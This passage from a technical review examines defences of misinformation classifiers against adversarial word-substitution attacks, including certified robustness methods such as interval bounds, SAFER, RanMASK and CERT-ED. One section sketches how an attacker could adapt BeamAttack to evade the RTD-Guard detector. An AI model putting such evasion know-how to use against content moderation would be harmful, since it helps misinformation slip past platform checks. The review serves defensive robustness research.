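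The gains were smaller on rewrites unlike those in training. On PolitiFact, MANTIS correctly classified 93.7% of the original articles and at least 90% of each of its own three sets of rewrites. On four sets of style changes from the SheepDog study, its accuracy was between 82% and 89%, and AdSent did better on two of the four. When the classifier was trained on English celebrity news and tested on Chinese posts, it correctly classified only 61% of the original posts, and rewrites flipped 18.8% of its correct decisions.

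These flip rates are far below those in BODEGA, mainly because the attack is much weaker. It makes three rewrites without querying the classifier, whereas BERT-ATTACK tries dozens or hundreds of variants and keeps whatever works. In addition, half of the test articles are real news made to look sensational, which a spreader of misinformation has no reason to produce. *MANTIS* includes no word-substitution attack, so whether the training helps against BeamAttack is unknown. The approach would also make little sense for BODEGA's hyperpartisan news task, where writing style is nearly the only evidence available to the classifier.

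### Attackers who know the defence

InCrediblAE's hardened RoBERTa faced the most demanding test of these defences. Six teams had a week to query the defended classifier itself, see its scores and adjust their attacks. This may partly explain why it looks like the weakest defence.

Chai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, and they argue that a defence should hold up even then. But they ran four existing attacks, none designed to defeat averaging. In the tests of the full ARHOCD system, they also appear to have prepared one set of altered texts and given it to every detector. An attacker who queried ARHOCD directly could search for wordings that lower the average score. The search would be slow, and random differences between rewrites would make the scores noisy, but a wording that still worked after rewriting would defeat the defence.

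RTD-Guard would be easier to adapt to. Its tests assume an attacker who can query the classifier but ignores the detector. Since anyone can download ELECTRA, an attacker could run the same check privately and count an altered text as a success only if

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and S(x*) ≤ 0.09

The extended BeamAttack would need very little modification to look for texts that evade the detector. It already collects several texts that flip the decision, usually ten, before choosing one. Checking each would take one extra query, for the masked version. If all of them failed, the search could continue until it found a flip that didn't depend on the five most suspicious words. This would probably lower the success rate and require larger changes to the text, but nobody has measured by how much. The 98% detection rate therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade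 it.

A platform could limit queries to make such searches harder, and keep its choice of detector secret. A developer can also run the adapted attack before release and retrain the classifier on the examples it finds. If the attack then finds nothing, a different attack might still succeed, but a proof of robustness would cover every substitution in a stated set.

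## Guarantees against word substitution

For a given text x and a table of allowed synonyms for each of its words, a certificate proves that the classifier f satisfies f(x*) = f(x) for every text x* that an attacker can make by replacing any of the words with their listed synonyms. The proof holds however the attacker searches, so using a wider beam or more queries can't produce an allowed substitution that changes the prediction.

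Trying every combination of substitutions is impossible for most texts. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes per word, and the median film review in their test still had 10³¹ possible versions. Certification methods instead calculate a limit on how much the substitutions can change the classifier's output.

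### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Accuracy under attack, by contrast, covers only one particular attack. The quantity of real interest is robust accuracy, the share of texts that it labels correctly in every allowed version. If the attack keeps to the same table as the certificate, then

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

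Accuracy under attack can overestimate a classifier's robustness because the attack may miss a combination of substitutions that works, while certified accuracy can underestimate it because the proof may fail for a text whose predicted label no allowed combination would change.

Jia and colleagues measured both figures for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB film reviews, using a genetic attack:

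| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The second network's robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. The third network's is known almost exactly, since a better attack using the same synonyms could lower it by less than one percentage point. The tradeoff was that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

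### Interval bound propagation

The third network's certificates come from interval bound propagation. This method replaces each word's vector with a box that contains the vectors of all its allowed substitutes, then calculates the range of values each part of the network can produce.

Take an invented two-word text, "shocking claim", in which "startling" may replace "shocking" and "assertion" may replace "claim". The word vectors have two coordinates:

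| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| shocking | (2, 1) |
| startling | (1, 2) |
| claim | (1, 0) |
| assertion | (0, 1) |

The network adds the two vectors to get (s₁, s₂). Its score for "non-credible" is s₁ + s₂ + 1, and its score for "credible" is s₁ − s₂, or 0 if that is negative. The original text gives (3, 1), so "non-credible" wins by 5 to 2. The certificate takes four steps:

1. Draw the boxes. Both coordinates of the first word lie between 1 and 2, and both coordinates of the second lie between 0 and 1.
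2. Add them. Both s₁ and s₂ lie between 1 and 3.
3. Calculate the range of each score. "Non-credible" lies between 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. "Credible" lies between 0 and 3 − 1 = 2.
4. Compare the worst cases. The lowest possible score for "non-credible" is 3 and the highest possible score for "credible" is 2, so no allowed replacement can change the label.

The ranges are wider than they need to be. All four real texts score 5 for "non-credible". The minimum of 3 comes from the point (1, 1), which is inside the box but matches none of the texts. If the network subtracted 1 instead of adding it, the four texts would score 3 for "non-credible" and at most 2 for "credible", so the label still could not change. But the calculated minimum would drop to 1, and the proof would fail.

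This slack builds up from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found the method unusable with BERT because the bounds grow exponentially with the network's depth, as the 2022 paper explains. Jia and colleagues kept the slack small in shallower networks by including the worst case in training:

total loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

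where κ sets the balance. Training took two to four times as long as usual, but certificates for 1,000 reviews then took five seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same technique to replaced characters as well as synonyms.

Jia and colleagues found that giving all synonyms the same vector, so that swapping them changes nothing, loses too much information. Synonyms of synonyms have to share the vector too, and 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

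### SAFER: a vote among random copies

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoid calculations inside the network, so their method also works with BERT. It is a form of randomised smoothing, which classifies many random variants of an input and takes the majority label:

1. For each word, SAFER collects its synonyms, their synonyms and so on, and keeps up to 100 of the closest words as a replacement set.
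2. It makes 5,000 copies of the text, drawing every word at random from its replacement set.
3. It classifies the copies. The label with the most votes is the decision.
4. It certifies the decision if the majority is larger than any shift an attacker could cause.

An attacker who replaces a word changes the set from which the copies draw. If the old and new sets share 95 of their 100 words, their overlap is 0.95. With several replaced words, the largest possible shift in a label's share of the vote is

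q = 1 − (product of the overlaps)

In the worst case, all the affected votes move to the other label. With two labels, the decision is safe if p − q > 0.5, where p is the winner's share of the votes and q is the affected share. Suppose 80% of the copies vote "non-credible". Two replaced words with overlaps of 0.95 give q = 0.0975, so p − q is 0.7025 and the decision is safe. Seven such words give q = 0.302, which lowers p − q to 0.498, just below the threshold. Because 5,000 copies only estimate the true share, SAFER requires p − q to exceed about 0.523, and the certificate then holds with 99% confidence.

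Ye and colleagues certify reviews against replacing every word at once, even at an overlap of 0.95, because many words belong to small groups of synonyms. If a group has fewer than 100 words, all its members have the same replacement set, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote.

The limit of 100 is a compromise. With a convolutional network on IMDB, it gave a certified accuracy of 81.2%. A limit of 20 gave 65.6%, because the sets overlapped too little. At a limit of 1,000, the copies differed so much from the original wording that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.5%, and certified accuracy to 65.1%.

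With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, the convolutional network reached only 24.92%, though this was higher than the 14.00% from interval bounds. Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the synonym table used. The interval method of Jia and colleagues scored 74.2% in their own test and 79.74% in this one, which used different synonyms and a different sample of reviews.

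### RanMASK: no synonym table

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random selection of words in each copy instead of replacing them. The certificate then covers any change to a given number of words, including misspellings.

If a text has h words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker changes d, the share of copies that contain at least one changed word is

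Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The other copies are the same as before the attack, so the decision is safe if p − Δ > 0.5. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β, the share of copies containing a changed word that vote for the winning label, which makes the condition easier to meet. But β has to be estimated, and *MaskPure* (2024) describes approximating it by p. An attacker who targets the most influential words could exceed that estimate, so β = 1 is the safe choice.

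The method needs very heavy masking. For a 40-word text with five changed words, masking 40% of the text leaves at least one changed word visible in over 99% of the copies, so no certificate is possible. Masking 90% lowers this to 43%, and a certificate is then possible if 93% of the copies get the same label. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in the news-topic collection AG News against any five changed words, and more than half of single film-review sentences against any two. In the *MaskPure* comparison, raising the masking rate from 40% to 90% on AG News raised the median certificate from one word to five but lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1%. A 22-word propaganda sentence would have only two words left at the 90% rate.

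### Growth Bound Matrix and S-GBT

Two newer methods limit how quickly a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a Growth Bound Matrix M. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on the size of the first derivative of output i with respect to input coordinate j, over all inputs. If a substitution moves coordinate j by δⱼ, then

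change in output i ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

For example, with limits of 0.5 and 0.2 and movements of 0.4 and 1, the output can change by at most 0.4. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards lower sensitivity:

total loss = (1 − β) × ordinary loss + β × Σ Mᵢⱼ

The developer chooses the weight β. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs (the recurrent networks inside a BiLSTM) and S4, a newer kind of sequence model. Training a BiLSTM for one pass through the data took 25 seconds with their method, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds.

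S-GBT, the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, also limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, call these limits Tᵢⱼₖ and add their sum to the loss with a weight of its own. The method covers LSTMs and convolutional networks. Their bound is

change in output i ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

The new bound is the earlier bound plus a term that can't be negative, so for the same network it is never tighter than the earlier one, although they describe the resulting guarantee as tighter. Any benefit must come from the effect on training.

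The table gives the published accuracies for convolutional networks on IMDB reviews and on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic:

| Method and data | Unaltered | Under PWWS | Under genetic attack | Under swarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, IMDB | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| Growth Bound Matrix, IMDB | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| S-GBT, IMDB | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
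| Interval bounds, Yahoo | 63.1% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| Growth Bound Matrix, Yahoo | 72.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| S-GBT, Yahoo | 63.3% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 90.7% |

In the last column, 84.3% for the Growth Bound Matrix and 90.7% for S-GBT are accuracies under the swarm attack, though both papers call them "certified robust accuracy". PWWS reduced the Growth Bound Matrix network's accuracy to 76.3%, so 84.3% can't be a guarantee against all the attacks in the test. Neither paper reports how many texts have labels that its bound proves safe. For LSTMs, both papers calculate the bound only for the last step in each direction, so certifying a whole text would need further work.

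S-GBT's accuracy is higher under attack than on unaltered texts because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had classified correctly. On Yahoo, the network classified 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, and 90.7% of those stayed correct under attack, which is about 57% of all texts. Bouri and Saoud describe their test texts as a random sample. If their figures include texts that the network had already misclassified, the Growth Bound Matrix's 67.3% is better than S-GBT's 57%, and the same conversion puts S-GBT behind in all 12 combinations of network, dataset and attack.

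### Replacements outside the table

A certificate based on synonyms doesn't cover most of the extended BeamAttack's substitutions, because few of RoBERTa's suggestions are synonyms. For example, it suggests "pants" as a replacement for "together". The original BeamAttack can also go beyond synonyms, because it uses suggestions from BERT. Ye and colleagues leave attacks that use words outside the synonym list to future work.

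Ye and colleagues write that SAFER's certified accuracy of 87.35% guarantees at least that accuracy under TextFooler. This is true only if TextFooler takes its substitutes from their table, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. By default, TextFooler accepts more distant words. Bouri and Saoud list SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler as 9.5%, slightly worse than the 10.3% of an undefended BERT. Their version of SAFER was more accurate than plain BERT on unaltered reviews, so its settings may have differed from those that Ye and colleagues certified.

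A defender could add the language model's suggestions to the substitution table, but these include antonyms and unrelated words. The boxes would grow, and the classifier would have to give a text the same label whether it contained "safe" or "dangerous". The extended BeamAttack's suggestions also change after each substitution. Jia and colleagues had this problem with the genetic attack and based the lists of allowed substitutions on the original text alone, because the changing set was too hard to define.

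Interval bounds, SAFER, both growth-bound methods and RanMASK also don't cover word deletion, because they assume that the number of words stays the same. RanMASK compares texts position by position, and deleting the first word moves all the others forward by one place, so almost every position counts as changed.

A synonym certificate still has some value because it rules out the attacks most likely to preserve the message. An attacker who has to use a word outside the synonym table, such as "pants", may flip the label but lose the message. Look-alike letters are a more serious omission, because the table doesn't cover them either and they hardly affect what a person reads.

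### Certificates for news articles

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (*Text-CRS*, 2023) were the first to extend smoothing to inserted, deleted and reordered words. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on reviews and news topics. But Huang, Marchant and colleagues (*CERT-ED*, 2024) calculate that these certificates don't guarantee safety against even one arbitrary edit in any text longer than two words.

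CERT-ED deletes random words from each copy and takes a vote. If it deletes each word with probability r, and the two leading labels receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the vote, the number of edits it can certify is

log(1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2) / log r, rounded down

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, so this certificate covers every change the extended BeamAttack can make, up to the stated number of edits. It also covers swaps of look-alike letters, because a word with a swapped letter counts as a replaced word.

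Huang and colleagues tested it on LUN and SatNews, two collections for detecting unreliable news, and on more common datasets. Each cell for the two defences gives the accuracy on unaltered texts and the median number of certified changes. For RanMASK, the number of changes includes only replacements.

| Data | Average words | RoBERTa, undefended | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% / 6 | 98.3% / 6 |
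| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1% / 7 | 92.1% / 8 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% / 2 | 88.3% / 2 |
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9% / 2 | 93.3% / 2 |

Certificates exist for misinformation data and for long articles. A certificate covering six changes would stop many beam-search attacks, since the extended BeamAttack most often needs only one substitution.

However, the result for LUN probably reflects how easy the task is. CERT-ED deleted 90% of the words, leaving about 27 per article, and was still 98% accurate. Its median of six is the most the formula allows at that deletion rate, however long the article is and even if the vote is unanimous. IMDB reviews are nearly as long, but their median is only two. None of these papers includes a BODEGA task, but BODEGA's news classifiers make far more mistakes than those for LUN, so their votes would probably be closer and their certificates smaller.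 The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 1,000 copies of each text to classify it and 4,000 more to certify it.

For fact checking, a certificate against arbitrary edits isn't desirable. If changing a year makes a true claim false, a classifier certified against any one-word change to the true claim would have to accept the false one as well. A good synonym table avoids this by not listing other years as substitutes, but then the certificate doesn't cover attacks that change the year.
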